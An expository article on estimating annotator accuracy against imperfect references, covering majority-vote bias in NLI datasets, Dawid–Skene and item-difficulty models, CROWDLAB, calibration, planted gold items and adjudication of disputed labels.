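A labeller whose own vote counts towards the majority automatically shares some of its mistakes. In an example from Walter and Irwig, three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Measured against the majority vote of the three, the radiologists missed 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8% of the positive cases. The miss rates estimated with a statistical model that treats each man's true condition as unknown are much higher,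 at 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%.

The published counts show that the readers' own votes account for nearly all of the difference. When the other two readers both saw thickening, the three readers missed it 24%, 36% and 26% of the time. The model assumes independent errors, but Walter and Irwig note that the results would also fit correlated errors between the first and third readers. In that case, even the higher miss rates could be too low.

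### Scores against the people who wrote the items

Comparing a panel's average score against its own majority with its average score against an expert is less informative than it looks. On each item, the majority label is the one that most of the panel chose, so no other label could match more of them. Averaged over the panel, exact scores against the majority therefore can't be lower than scores against any other reference, even one that is always right. For example, Los Angeles is east of Reno, but if four people out of five think it is west, the five average 80% against their own majority and 20% against the correct answer.

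The best-known published pairs of figures come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed crowdworkers photo captions. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. These were labeled entailment, neutral and contradiction, so every sentence pair had a label from its writer from the start. Each of about 57,000 pairs also received labels from four other workers. A label needed three of the five votes, including the writer's, to become the majority label.

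Other teams copied the procedure. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) applied it to ten kinds of English text, from travel guides to telephone calls. For *OCNLI* (Hu, Richardson and colleagues, 2020), language students at Chinese universities wrote and labeled the sentences. *KLUE* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021) built a Korean set.

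| Dataset | Labels matching the majority | Labels matching the item writer | Majority differs from writer | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (Bowman and colleagues) | 89.0% | 85.8% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| MultiNLI (Williams and colleagues) | 88.7% | 85.2% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| OCNLI (Hu and colleagues), four subsets | 86.7–88.9% | 79.7–82.3% | 8.8–10.1% | 1.2–1.7% |
| KLUE-NLI (Park and colleagues) | 92.6% | 90.9% | 2.7% | 0.5% |

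In every set, individual labels matched the majority label more often than the writer's label, as expected from the arithmetic. Every gap is within its limit, which is the share of items where the majority disagreed with the writer or there was no majority. For SNLI, the gap is 3.2 points and the limit is 8.8 points.

The 85.8% for SNLI seems to count each writer's own label as a match. Only 58.3% of the votes were unanimous. In the rest, at most three of the other four workers can have matched the writer, and at most one if the writer was outside the majority. The other workers therefore can't have matched the writers more than about 85.2% of the time. Without the self-matches, the figure falls to about 82%. Hu and colleagues appear to have left the self-matches out, so on this measure their Chinese set is much closer to SNLI than it looks in the table.

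The 89.0% is inflated too, because every label helped to decide the majority it was scored against. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists how close the votes were on 9,842 of the SNLI pairs. Scoring each label against the other four votes, with half a point for ties, would give about 83% if all the narrow majorities were 3–2 splits, and more if some were 3–1–1. Most of the gap between 89.0% and 85.8% may therefore come from the way the votes were counted.

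The SNLI figures support the claim that other people usually recognised what the writers meant. The writer's label matched the majority on 91.2% of all pairs, and on 93% of those that had a majority, so writers agreed with the majority slightly more often than the average labeller did (89.0%). The majority label differed from the writer's on 6.8% of pairs. If each pair has one correct label, at least one of the two was wrong on each of those pairs, so their error rates add up to at least 6.8%. But 89.0% is not the accuracy of an SNLI labeller, because the writer and the voters could have made the same mistakes.

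Annotators may sometimes disagree without being careless. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but not if they describe different events. The team tried to settle such cases by tying both sentences in a pair to one photo, and says this greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

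How researchers ask writers for items also affects how many are disputed. Hu and colleagues had some writers produce three sentences for each label instead of one, to push them beyond the obvious. In the two subsets where the researchers also encouraged variety or restricted words like "not", the majority disagreed with the writer on about 8% of first sentences and 11% to 12% of third sentences. A labeller who received more third sentences would tend to agree with the writers less often for that reason alone.

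### Labels carried over from other items

Reference labels can also be wrong because they were made for different text. XNLI is a multilingual test set built by translating English sentence pairs and keeping the English labels. Hu and colleagues mixed 200 of its Chinese pairs with 200 pairs originally written in Chinese, which already had majority labels, and gave all 400 to new labellers. The new majority matched the existing label on 84% of the pairs written in Chinese but only 67% of the translated ones.

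The 84% on untranslated pairs is a useful control. The new vote failed to confirm the old label on 16% of those pairs, compared with 33% of the translated ones, so only about half of the 33% is specific to the translated set. On 8.5% of the translated pairs, most labellers said the two sentences were unrelated, an answer the inherited labels don't include. Some of the Chinese made little sense, such as a premise that meant roughly "run Slient, run Deep, run answer".

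Park and colleagues ran a similar check with four students of Korean linguistics, who labelled 100 pairs from KorNLI, a machine-translated set that inherited its labels, and 100 from KLUE-NLI. The students' individual labels matched the existing ones 64.5% of the time on KorNLI and 91% of the time on KLUE-NLI. The same four people labelled both sets, so a general lack of skill can't explain the lower score. Their majority label differed from the existing one on 26 of the KorNLI pairs and none of the KLUE-NLI pairs.

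The students' majority could still be wrong. They chose "neutral" for 57% of the translated pairs, although only about a third had inherited that label, and they often reported that they did not quite understand one of the sentences. "Neutral" is a natural choice for a confused reader, so several students could agree on it without any of them working out how the sentences were related. The check is good evidence that the inherited labels are a poor reference for scoring people, but weaker evidence of what the labels should be.

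Reference labels can also differ because the people who assigned them saw different evidence. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) took 225 SNLI pairs labeled "neutral" and had five people label each pair twice, first with the caption and then with the photo it described. With the caption, most pairs stayed neutral, but 31 moved to entailment. Replacing the caption with the photo changed the majority label on 51.1% of the pairs. The team deliberately chose many pairs whose labels were likely to change, so this figure is not typical of SNLI. But if a study scored people who had seen the photos against labels from people who had seen only the captions, the difference in evidence would cause much of the disagreement.

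### How close the vote was

An average score combines items with unanimous votes and items with close votes. Elangovan and colleagues treat a new labeller's choice as the toss of a weighted coin. If three of five experts chose the majority label, a sixth expert who judges as they do has about a 60% chance of choosing it too. The expected score over a set of items is then the average share of votes that the majority label received.

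They tested this on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, by scoring three radiologists against the majority labels of five others. The table shows the results for one condition, an enlarged heart, next to those for a simulated person whose labels follow the SNLI votes. The simulation should reproduce the vote shares, so it mainly illustrates the idea, while the radiologists' results actually test it.

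| Votes for the majority label | Simulated person on SNLI (items) | Three outside radiologists (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 61% (1,507) | 66% (142) |
| 4 of 5 | 80% (2,845) | 79% (196) |
| 5 of 5 | 100% (5,483) | 98% (162) |

Over all 500 X-rays, the three radiologists agreed with the panel's majority 81% of the time on average. The majority's average vote share was also 81%, so the radiologists did about as well as another member of the panel could expect to. A score against a majority is easier to interpret when compared with the average vote share than with 100%.

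Differences in skill are also harder to see when the vote is close. In judging whether X-rays showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, the radiologists scored 98% on the unanimous items and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 72%. Where the vote was 3–2, the radiologists scored 67% and the model scored 60%. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement and relying mainly on items with high agreement.

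This advice works well for detecting people who can't do the task. It is less helpful for finding the best specialists, because unanimous items are often easy. The method also treats the majority label as correct. If the majority is right on only 60% of the items with a 3–2 vote, a perfect labeller would score 60% on them, the same as a typical panel member.

An expert's labels can show whether close votes are also the ones a specialist would dispute. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of political parties. Crowdworkers judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration and, if so, whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Three or six people labelled each comment in the test set, and an independent expert labelled 120 of them without seeing the earlier answers.

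The expert matched the crowd majority on 106 of the 120 comments (88.3%). The match rate was 96.3% on the 81 comments where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% on the 39 where it split. Those 39 comments accounted for 11 of the 14 disagreements. In a 2–1 vote, 67% of the crowdworkers chose the majority label, so the expert matched the majority on split comments about as often as another crowdworker might have.

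Hakimi and colleagues also found that the expert's average kappa with individual crowdworkers was 0.65, while the crowdworkers' average kappa with one another was 0.47. In their view, this justifies combining the workers' labels into a majority. The gap suggests that some of the disagreement among the workers was random error, which a vote can reduce. But an expert who shared the crowd's most common misreading would also agree with the workers more than they agreed with one another.

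If each comment has a correct label, the 14 disagreements mean that the expert's and the majority's error rates on this sample add up to at least 11.7%. The sample is small, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 93%. But on these 120 comments, a labeller's scores against the expert and against the majority can differ by at most 11.7 points. The limit is 3.7 points on the unanimous comments and 28 on the split ones.

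## Estimating error rates without trusting either reference

To correct a labeller's score for mistakes in the reference, researchers need to know how accurate the reference is, and they seldom do. They can instead add a third set of labels. If all three sources label the same yes/no items and make their mistakes independently, researchers can work out each source's accuracy from how often the three agree with one another.

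### Three independent sources

Suppose an expert, a peer majority and a labeller all answer the same yes/no questions. Each is as accurate on the items where the right answer is yes as on those where it is no. Let *q* be twice a source's accuracy minus 1, so *q* is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a coin toss. If two sources agree on a share *A* of the items, then:

*2A − 1 = (q of one source) × (q of the other)*

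| Pair | Agreement | 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and majority | 74% | 0.48 |
| Expert and labeller | 66% | 0.32 |
| Majority and labeller | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the expert's two products and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is the square of the expert's *q*. The expert's *q* is 0.8, so the expert's accuracy is 90%. The majority's *q* is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and the labeller's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%. The labeller scored only 66% against the expert and 62% against the majority because both references were sometimes wrong.

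The equations have a second solution, in which every *q* is negative and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. This solution gives the same agreement rates, so researchers need some other reason to believe that the sources do better than chance.

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to combine labels from computer programs as well as people. For example, to find television interviews with Bernie Sanders, an analyst might combine a face recogniser with a program that searches the captions for his name. When there are more than three sources, the paper calculates a source's accuracy in every group of three that includes it and whose errors should be independent, then takes the mean or median of the results.

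Small samples are a problem because the calculation divides by one of the products. On 100 items, an agreement of 62% has a standard error of about 5 points. If the majority and the labeller happened to agree on 58% instead, the expert's estimated accuracy would be 99%, and at 56% it would be 107%, which is impossible.

The method also goes wrong when one class is harder to label than the other. Suppose 20% of comments are harmful, and each of three sources correctly labels 95% of the harmless comments but only 50% of the harmful ones. Each source is then right on 86% of all comments. Because the sources make most of their mistakes on harmful comments, each pair agrees on 82.4% of all comments, and the method estimates each source's accuracy at about 90%.

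### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated separate error rates for each class. They worked on patient records, where several doctors may note different answers to the same question and nobody knows the true one. Their model includes the class frequencies, which are the shares of items that truly belong to each class, and an error table for each labeller, which gives the probability that they choose each label for each true class. For example, a labeller might call 95% of harmless comments harmless but only 50% of harmful comments harmful.

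If researchers knew the true classes, they could fill in the tables by counting. If they knew the tables, they could estimate the true classes. The procedure alternates between the two:

1. Take the majority label of each item as a first guess at its class.
2. Count how often each labeller gave each label to items of each guessed class. This produces the error tables, and the guesses themselves produce the class frequencies.
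3. Use the tables and frequencies to calculate the probability that each item belongs to each class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities as the new guesses until the results stop changing. An item with an 80% probability of being harmful counts as 0.8 of a harmful item and 0.2 of a harmless one.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. For each class, the program multiplies the class frequency by each labeller's probability of giving the label they gave if that class were correct. It then divides each result by the sum of the results for all classes.

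Suppose an expert who is right 95% of the time says yes to an item, and three labellers who are each right 60% of the time say no. Yes and no are equally common overall.

- If the answer is yes, the expert is right and the three labellers are wrong: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0304.
- If the answer is no, the expert is wrong and the three labellers are right: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0054.

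The model gives yes a probability of 0.0304 / (0.0304 + 0.0054), or about 85%, even though three of the four labels are no. Eight such labellers would all have to say no to outweigh the expert. The probability also depends on how common each answer is. If the right answer were yes for only 10% of items, the same four labels would give yes a probability of about 38%.

The tables also let the model use labels that would seem worthless judging by accuracy alone. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) points out that a biased labeller can often be wrong and still be informative. If someone calls nearly everything harmful, their "harmful" labels are weak evidence, but their rare "harmless" labels may be strong evidence. A labeller who gives the same mix of answers regardless of the item has no effect on the result, because their probabilities cancel out. In a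 yes/no task, a labeller who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided there are enough honest labellers for the model to tell the two apart.

Passonneau and Carpenter took many sentences containing one of 45 words and had up to 25 crowdworkers choose the word's dictionary sense in each. The model gave most sentences a label with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, but that certainty is reliable only to the extent that the model's assumptions hold. The crowd labels cost less than half as much as the conventional ones.

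### Testing the assumptions

The procedure still relies partly on the majority. Its equations, like those of the three-source method, have a mirror-image solution in which every label has the opposite meaning. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to AI judges, picks the solution that agrees better with the majority votes. Starting the estimation from the majority votes usually leads to the same choice. If most labellers were wrong on most items, the model would therefore rank the worst labellers first.

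A more common problem is that labellers share mistakes, whereas the model assumes independent errors within each class. Suppose an expert is right on 80% of yes/no items and two labellers are each right on 70%. If all errors were independent, the labellers would agree with each other on 58% of items. But they trained together and learned to make the same mistakes, so they agree on 80%. Each still agrees with the expert on 62%. The three-source method then estimates the labellers' accuracy at 89% and the expert's at 65%. If errors were independent, the labellers could agree this often only if both were usually right, so the method counts their disagreements with the expert mostly as the expert's errors. Dawid–Skene goes wrong in the same way.

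With only three sources, researchers can't detect shared mistakes from the agreement rates, because three accuracies can fit the three rates perfectly. With four sources there are six agreement rates, and researchers can estimate each source's accuracy from three different groups of three. If those estimates differ by more than chance would explain, some of the sources probably share mistakes. Researchers can't use this test to detect mistakes that all the sources share equally. For example, if four labellers are each right on 70% of items and every pair agrees on 80%, every group of three gives the same wrong accuracy estimate of 89%.

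The model also needs enough labels from each person. An error table for yes/no labels has two unknown numbers, but one for ten classes has 90, which is too many to estimate from 20 labels. According to *TLLC* (Zhang, Jiang and Li, 2025), crowdworkers typically label only a few items each, which leaves too little data to model them well.

Estimating error rates takes even more data when the labellers are weak. In the worked item, the model was given the expert's accuracy, 95%. Estimating it from the labels alone would depend on detecting that the three labellers agree with the expert on 59% of items but with one another on only 52%. On 1,000 items, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 52% would be hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from coin tosses.

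Finally, the Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one correct label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns that a majority vote may override defensible minority readings. Dawid–Skene can do more damage, because it also treats those readings as evidence that the labellers who gave them are unreliable, and gives their other labels less weight. For questions of taste, a labeller's estimated error rate mostly measures how unusual their opinions are.

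### Models with item difficulty

Labellers can also share mistakes because some items are hard for everyone. In the earlier example, labellers were right 80% of the time on three quarters of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, so their overall accuracy was 70%. Any two of them agreed on 64% of the items, which would lead the three-source method to overestimate their accuracy at 76%.

Item-difficulty models give each item its own number as well as each labeller. They come from the theory of school tests, and Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, compare labelling to a test whose answers nobody knows yet. In the simplest version:

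*probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

In a logistic model that subtracts an item's difficulty from a labeller's ability, a labeller with an ability of 1 is right 73% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 27% of the time on an item of difficulty 2. The popular 2009 model GLAD instead multiplies ability by a number that is larger for easier items. On yes/no items, it therefore assumes that a labeller who is better than chance on easy items is never worse than chance on hard ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD as having fewer numbers to estimate than Dawid–Skene and allowing for difficulty, but assuming, as Dawid–Skene does not, that a labeller is as likely to mark a true "yes" as "no" as the reverse on equally difficult items.

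These models can't correct items on which most people are wrong unless the better labellers answer differently from the rest. In the example, everyone has the same skill, and 60% of labellers choose the wrong answer to each hard item. The votes would look the same if that answer were correct. A difficulty model would treat the majority answer as correct and estimate the labellers' accuracy at 75%, because it would count them as right 60% of the time on the hard items instead of 40%.

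Wullschleger and colleagues tested several difficulty models on six datasets that had both crowd labels and expert answers. They fitted the models twice, first without the expert answers, starting from the majority vote, and then with the expert answers. On most datasets, the two fits gave similar estimates of labellers' ability and items' difficulty. The difficulty models found the right labels more reliably across datasets than most of the alternatives, but they were not always the best.

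*CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty images in a dataset, used an adapted version of GLAD to combine votes from labellers. Samples had 10 votes on average, but some had only one and others had 225. Because the team had little control over who voted, it changed the model's starting assumption to treat a typical labeller as no better than chance. The model estimated that 8.4% of its "label error" verdicts and 1.3% of its "near duplicate" verdicts were wrong. Such estimates are useful for comparing parts of a dataset, but they depend on the model's assumptions and would miss any mistake that most voters shared.

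### Comparisons with the majority vote

When errors are independent and labellers differ in skill, a vote with learned weights should beat a plain majority vote. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) confirmed this in simulations with six judges and 200 items. Results on real labels are more mixed. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on six crowdsourced datasets with known answers. These included an iterative weighted majority vote, which repeatedly gives more weight to labellers who match the current result and then recalculates the result.

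| Items | Classes | Labels per item | Plain majority | Weighted majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,715 | 2 | 3 | 90.5% | 92.8% |
| 700 | 10 | 4 | 70.7% | 79.9% |
| 4,999 | 2 | 5 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| 2,040 | 2 | 5 | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 2 | 20 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 300 | 5 | 20 | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Weighting made a large difference on only one dataset, which had ten classes and about four labels per item. It made no difference with 20 labels per item.

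Purificato and colleagues also prove when no method can beat a majority vote. If all labellers have the same error rate on a yes/no task, their votes should count equally, so only the class frequencies can improve on the majority. The majority vote is then as good as any method, even one given the exact error rate, as long as each class's share of the items is larger than the error rate. If the two classes are equally common, this holds for any labellers who do better than chance.

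Majority voting fails when a class is rare and labellers are weak. Suppose 20% of comments are harmful and three labellers are each right 70% of the time. A comment that two of them call harmful has only a 37% chance of being harmful, so the most accurate method would overrule every 2–1 vote for "harmful". In a simulation with these figures, the majority was right on 78.6% of items and the most accurate method on 84.1%. But that method would find only the 34% of harmful comments that all three labellers called harmful, while the majority would find 78%, so it would be the wrong choice for anyone who mainly needs to find harmful comments.

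Shared mistakes are another reason complicated methods often gain little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models judge items from four datasets. A plain majority was right on 72.0%, 77.7%, 88.7% and 92.7% of items, and Dawid–Skene on 70.7%, 77.6%, 89.5% and 92.7%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, so no way of weighting their votes could have produced the right answer. For 22 of those items, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the reference label, so some of the models' answers may be defensible.

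*Towards a Foundation Model for Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CrowdFM, a single AI model trained in advance to combine labels, so it doesn't have to learn about each crowd from scratch. On 22 real datasets, it matched or beat methods fitted separately to each one.

### Adding a classifier to the vote

The methods above use only the labels and ignore the items themselves. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022), from the company Cleanlab, also trains an AI classifier on the majority labels and counts its predictions as votes. It weights each labeller by how far their rate of agreement with other labellers exceeds a baseline, which is how often someone who always gave the most common label overall would match the majority. It calculates the classifier's weight similarly, from its agreement with the majority, then multiplies it by the square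 root of the average number of labels per item.

Suppose always giving the same answer would match the majority 50% of the time, while labellers agree with one another 80% of the time. Each labeller's weight is 1 − 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.6. If the classifier also matches the majority 80% of the time and items have 2.25 labels on average, its weight is 0.6 × √2.25 = 0.9. One labeller says a photo shows a cat, which counts as an 80% probability of "cat" because labellers match the majority 80% of the time. The classifier gives "cat" a 10% probability. The weighted average is (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.9), or 38%, so the label is probably wrong. If three labellers had said "cat", the average would be 57%.

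A classifier is most useful when an item has few labels, because it can use what it learned from similar items that have more. Goh and colleagues tested this on 10,000 small photographs, using labels from the least accurate annotators so that the data would resemble a difficult project. They used each method to pick the 100 majority labels most likely to be wrong. With the weaker of two classifiers, CROWDLAB's selection contained about 18 times as many errors as a random sample. The ratio was 13 for Dawid–Skene, 16 for GLAD and 6 for the share of annotators who agreed with the majority. It was slightly higher, at 19, for the classifier's predictions alone, without using the votes again. When each photo had about 50 labels, majority voting was highly accurate.

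However, the classifier is not independent of the labellers, because it learns from the majority labels. If most labellers mistake one breed of dog for another, the classifier may learn the same mistake, and its agreement with them would make the wrong label look correct.

### How far to trust the probabilities

Dawid–Skene and related models attach a probability to every label. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, checked these probabilities on 39 datasets with human labels and known answers. On average, labels that Dawid–Skene or GLAD gave a 90% probability were right less than 90% of the time. Using the vote share as the probability instead underestimated accuracy, because the vote share reflects the accuracy of individual labellers, and a majority is usually more accurate than a single labeller.

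The average gap between the stated probability and the actual accuracy was 13.6 percentage points for Dawid–Skene and 12.0 for the vote share. Singer and colleagues prove that the probabilities would be right if the model described the labellers correctly, so the overconfidence must come from wrong assumptions or poor estimates. Counting several copies of one mistake as separate evidence would cause such overconfidence. A real project should therefore not take the 85% in the worked item literally. Rescaling the probabilities reduced the gap for Dawid–Skene to 5.9 points, but it requires some items with known answers.

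### Planting items with known answers

Researchers can mix items with known answers into the rest without telling the labellers which they are. A labeller's score on these items measures accuracy directly, even when labellers share the same mistakes. Researchers can also give the expert such items to measure the reference error that the correction formula needs.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used planted items to check one annotator in an audit of two image benchmarks, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard. The benchmarks' makers had selected pictures that AI models got wrong, and Guo wanted to know how often the label was at fault. The annotator marked the labels of 400 benchmark pictures as correct, wrong or unclear. Guo mixed in 30 photographs that two earlier teams had checked, half with correct labels and half with wrong ones.

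The annotator gave a definite answer for 14 of the 15 wrong labels and passed 4 of them as correct, a miss rate of 29%. None of the 15 correct labels was marked as wrong. An annotator who misses wrong labels will find too few of them, while one who raises false alarms will find too many:

*observed share = true share × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate*

Solving for the true share gives:

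*true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)*

If this annotator marked 20% of labels as wrong, the true share would be 0.20 / 0.71, or about 28%. Guo applied the same correction to the part of ImageNet-Hard that does not come from the original ImageNet collection, where the annotator had marked 41% of the decided labels as wrong. The correction raised that share to 57%. For ImageNet-A, it raised the share from 10% to 14%.

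Thirty planted items are not many. Missing 4 of 14 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 8% to 58%, which would turn the observed 20% into anything from 22% to 48%. The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Somebody who wrongly rejects 5% of correct labels would still pass 15 in a row almost half the time, and with that false-alarm rate the observed 20% would become 23% instead of 28%. (Guo gives a range of 40% to 90% for the 57%.)

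The same limits apply when researchers use planted items to score labellers. A labeller who gets 27 of 30 right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. Thirty items are enough to identify people who are guessing, but seldom to rank good labellers.

### When planted items do not represent the real ones

The correction assumes that labellers make mistakes at the same rates on real and planted items. Researchers usually plant items whose answers are easy to establish, which tend to be easy for labellers too. Guo chose photographs on which both earlier teams had agreed. The annotator marked only 1 of the 30 planted items as unclear, compared with 117 of the 400 real ones, and may therefore have missed more wrong labels among the real items than the 29% suggests.

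The planted items were also ordinary ImageNet photographs, while many of the audited ones were sketches or came from ObjectNet, whose labels come from how its photos were taken. The annotator marked 66% of the decided ObjectNet labels as wrong, and the correction raises this to 92%. Guo notes that the annotator may have marked some labels wrong because the object was impossible to recognise. If so, some of these verdicts were false alarms, and the correction made the estimate worse because it assumes there are none.

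Correcting a judge's result with error rates from poorly matched pictures can make the result worse, as Guo's tests of two AI judges show. The judges marked about 17% of the labels in one set of ImageNet-Hard pictures as wrong, when the true share was 32.4%. Guo then corrected their result using the judges' error rates on other sets of ImageNet photographs. Error rates from randomly chosen photographs happened to give exactly the right answer. Error rates from photographs that eight AI classifiers had all got wrong gave 5.8%, much further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. The published figures imply that the judges' false-alarm rate was about 14% on those photographs but only about 6% on the ImageNet-Hard set, so the correction subtracted far too much.

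Labellers can also behave differently if they recognise the planted items, for instance because the items repeat or contain obvious inserted errors. Their scores then measure how well they work when they know someone is checking.

To avoid these problems, researchers can draw the planted items at random from the real ones and establish the answers with better evidence than the labellers have, such as a patient's later diagnosis or a source document. They should keep the hard items, even though those answers take the most effort to establish, because dropping them would again make the planted set easier than the real items.

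## Re-examining the items on which expert and majority disagree

Error models and planted items can show how often an expert or a majority is wrong, but not why the two disagree on particular items, such as items 7 and 8 in the ten-answer example. To find out why, somebody has to reread those two answers.

### How to run the review

Researchers call such a review *adjudication*. To give the expert and the majority an equal chance of being found wrong, they can follow these steps:

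1. Take all the disputed items, or a random sample if there are too many. Add a random sample of undisputed items and shuffle the two together.
2. Choose reviewers who supplied none of the existing labels. They should know at least as much as the expert or have better evidence, such as a source document.
3. Have each reviewer label every item alone, before seeing any existing label.
4. Show the reviewer the existing labels and the reasons for them, in random order and without names.
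5. Let the reviewer choose a final label or answer "both defensible", "the rule is unclear" or "cannot be settled".
6. Have a second reviewer do the same. Record both sets of answers before the two reviewers discuss their differences.

The researchers then count the outcomes, which call for different responses:

| Outcome | What to do |
|---|---|
| Expert wrong | Correct the expert reference |
| Majority wrong | Correct the majority label and look for a misreading that the labellers share |
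| Both wrong (possible only with three or more labels) | Correct both |
| Both defensible | Accept either label when scoring |
| Rule unclear | Rewrite the rule and relabel every item it affects, disputed or not |
| Cannot be settled | Keep the item and calculate the score twice, once for and once against the labeller |

Hiding the names matters because a reviewer who knows that one label came from a professor and the other from five crowdworkers may side with the professor. If the reviewer also sees the reasons for each label, they can judge those reasons instead of counting how many people chose the label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked annotators to give a reason as they assigned each label, because explanations written later may not be the real ones.

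Reviewers can also settle a case by discussing it until they all agree. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) is an early study of this method in AI. It concerns grading eye damage caused by diabetes, which depends on tiny features such as microaneurysms (small bulges in blood vessels). Krause and colleagues note that people usually consider full consensus the best reference, but researchers had done little to compare it with other ways of resolving disagreements. In the version published in 2018, retinal specialists discussed images until they agreed, and the team used their consensus to measure the errors of individual graders and of majority decisions.

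Discussion suits this task, because a doctor who spots a tiny bulge can point it out to colleagues who missed it. But a study that uses the specialists' consensus as the reference can't detect a mistake they all came to agree on.

The specialists can resolve their disagreements without meeting in person. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, four panels did this through a software tool, and their grades agreed with those from a baseline procedure at weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. Panels that also used a rubric based on specific features of the eye needed fewer rounds to agree.

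### Why reviewing only the disagreements misleads

Reviewing only the disputed items can make a labeller look more accurate than they are, because undisputed labels can also be wrong. Many researchers don't check those labels because it seems like a waste of time. Suppose a labeller and a reference agree on 80 of 100 items, and reviewers of the other 20 side with the labeller on 12. The labeller's accuracy is 92% if all 80 undisputed labels are right, but 84% if the labeller and the reference made the same mistake on 8 of them.

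The reference's accuracy is overstated by the same amount. If reviewers side with it on the remaining 8 disputed items, its accuracy appears to be 88% but is really 80%. The 4-point difference between the labeller and the reference is correct either way, because the undisputed items add equally to both figures. A review of the disputed items can therefore show which of the two is more accurate, and by how many points, but not how accurate either is.

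It can also rank labellers wrongly. Someone who copied every label from the reference would have no disputed items to review, so they would score higher than this labeller despite being less accurate.

In medical testing this practice is known as *discrepant resolution*. In its 2007 guidance, the FDA calls it "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of a fallible reference, and also tells manufacturers not to present agreement as accuracy. In the FDA's example, a new test and an older method agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Checking the other 9 against a reference standard shows that the new test was right about 8 of them, which seems to raise its score to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about 7 of the 211 patients they agreed on, so the new test was right about 212 of the 220, or 96.4%.

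The score can only go up, because the review can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even deciding the disputed items by coin flip would improve it. In the 100-item example, coin flips would turn about 10 of the 20 disagreements into agreements and raise the score from 80% to 90%.

The remedy is to include a random sample of undisputed items and weight the results by how common each kind of item is:

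*accuracy = (undisputed share × share of undisputed labels that are right) + (disputed share × share of disputed items on which the labeller is right)*

Suppose a project has 1,000 items, of which 200 are disputed. Reviewers check all 200 and side with the labeller on 120. They also check 40 of the 800 undisputed items and find 4 wrong labels. Weighting each group by its share of the project gives the labeller an estimated accuracy of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 156 correct out of 240 reviewed items, or 65%, which is too low because disputed items make up most of the reviewed items but only a fifth of the project.

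The sample of undisputed items needs to be fairly large, since each mistake in it represents 20 in the full set. Finding 4 mistakes in 40 items is compatible with a true error rate of 3% to 24%, which puts the labeller's accuracy between 73% and 90%. If reviewers found 20 mistakes in 200 undisputed items, the accuracy range would narrow to between 80% and 87%. These figures assume that the reviewers are right. The FDA accepts this method only when the retest is a reference standard.

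Published studies still treat undisputed labels as correct. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an AI system with the 13 regional graders of a national eye-screening programme. If the system and a grader gave an image the same severity grade and no specialist had reviewed the image, the study used that grade as the reference. Both then counted as right, even if they had missed the same damage. The study can still show which was right more often, but it may overstate the accuracy of both.

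### When AI models choose the items to review

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used AI models to look for labelling mistakes in four datasets. Each item pairs a source text with a shorter text, such as a summary, and the label records whether the shorter text is consistent with the source. GPT-4 and PaLM2, prompted in several ways, jointly labelled 160 test items from each dataset. When their answer differed from the original label, two of the paper's authors labelled the item without seeing either answer.

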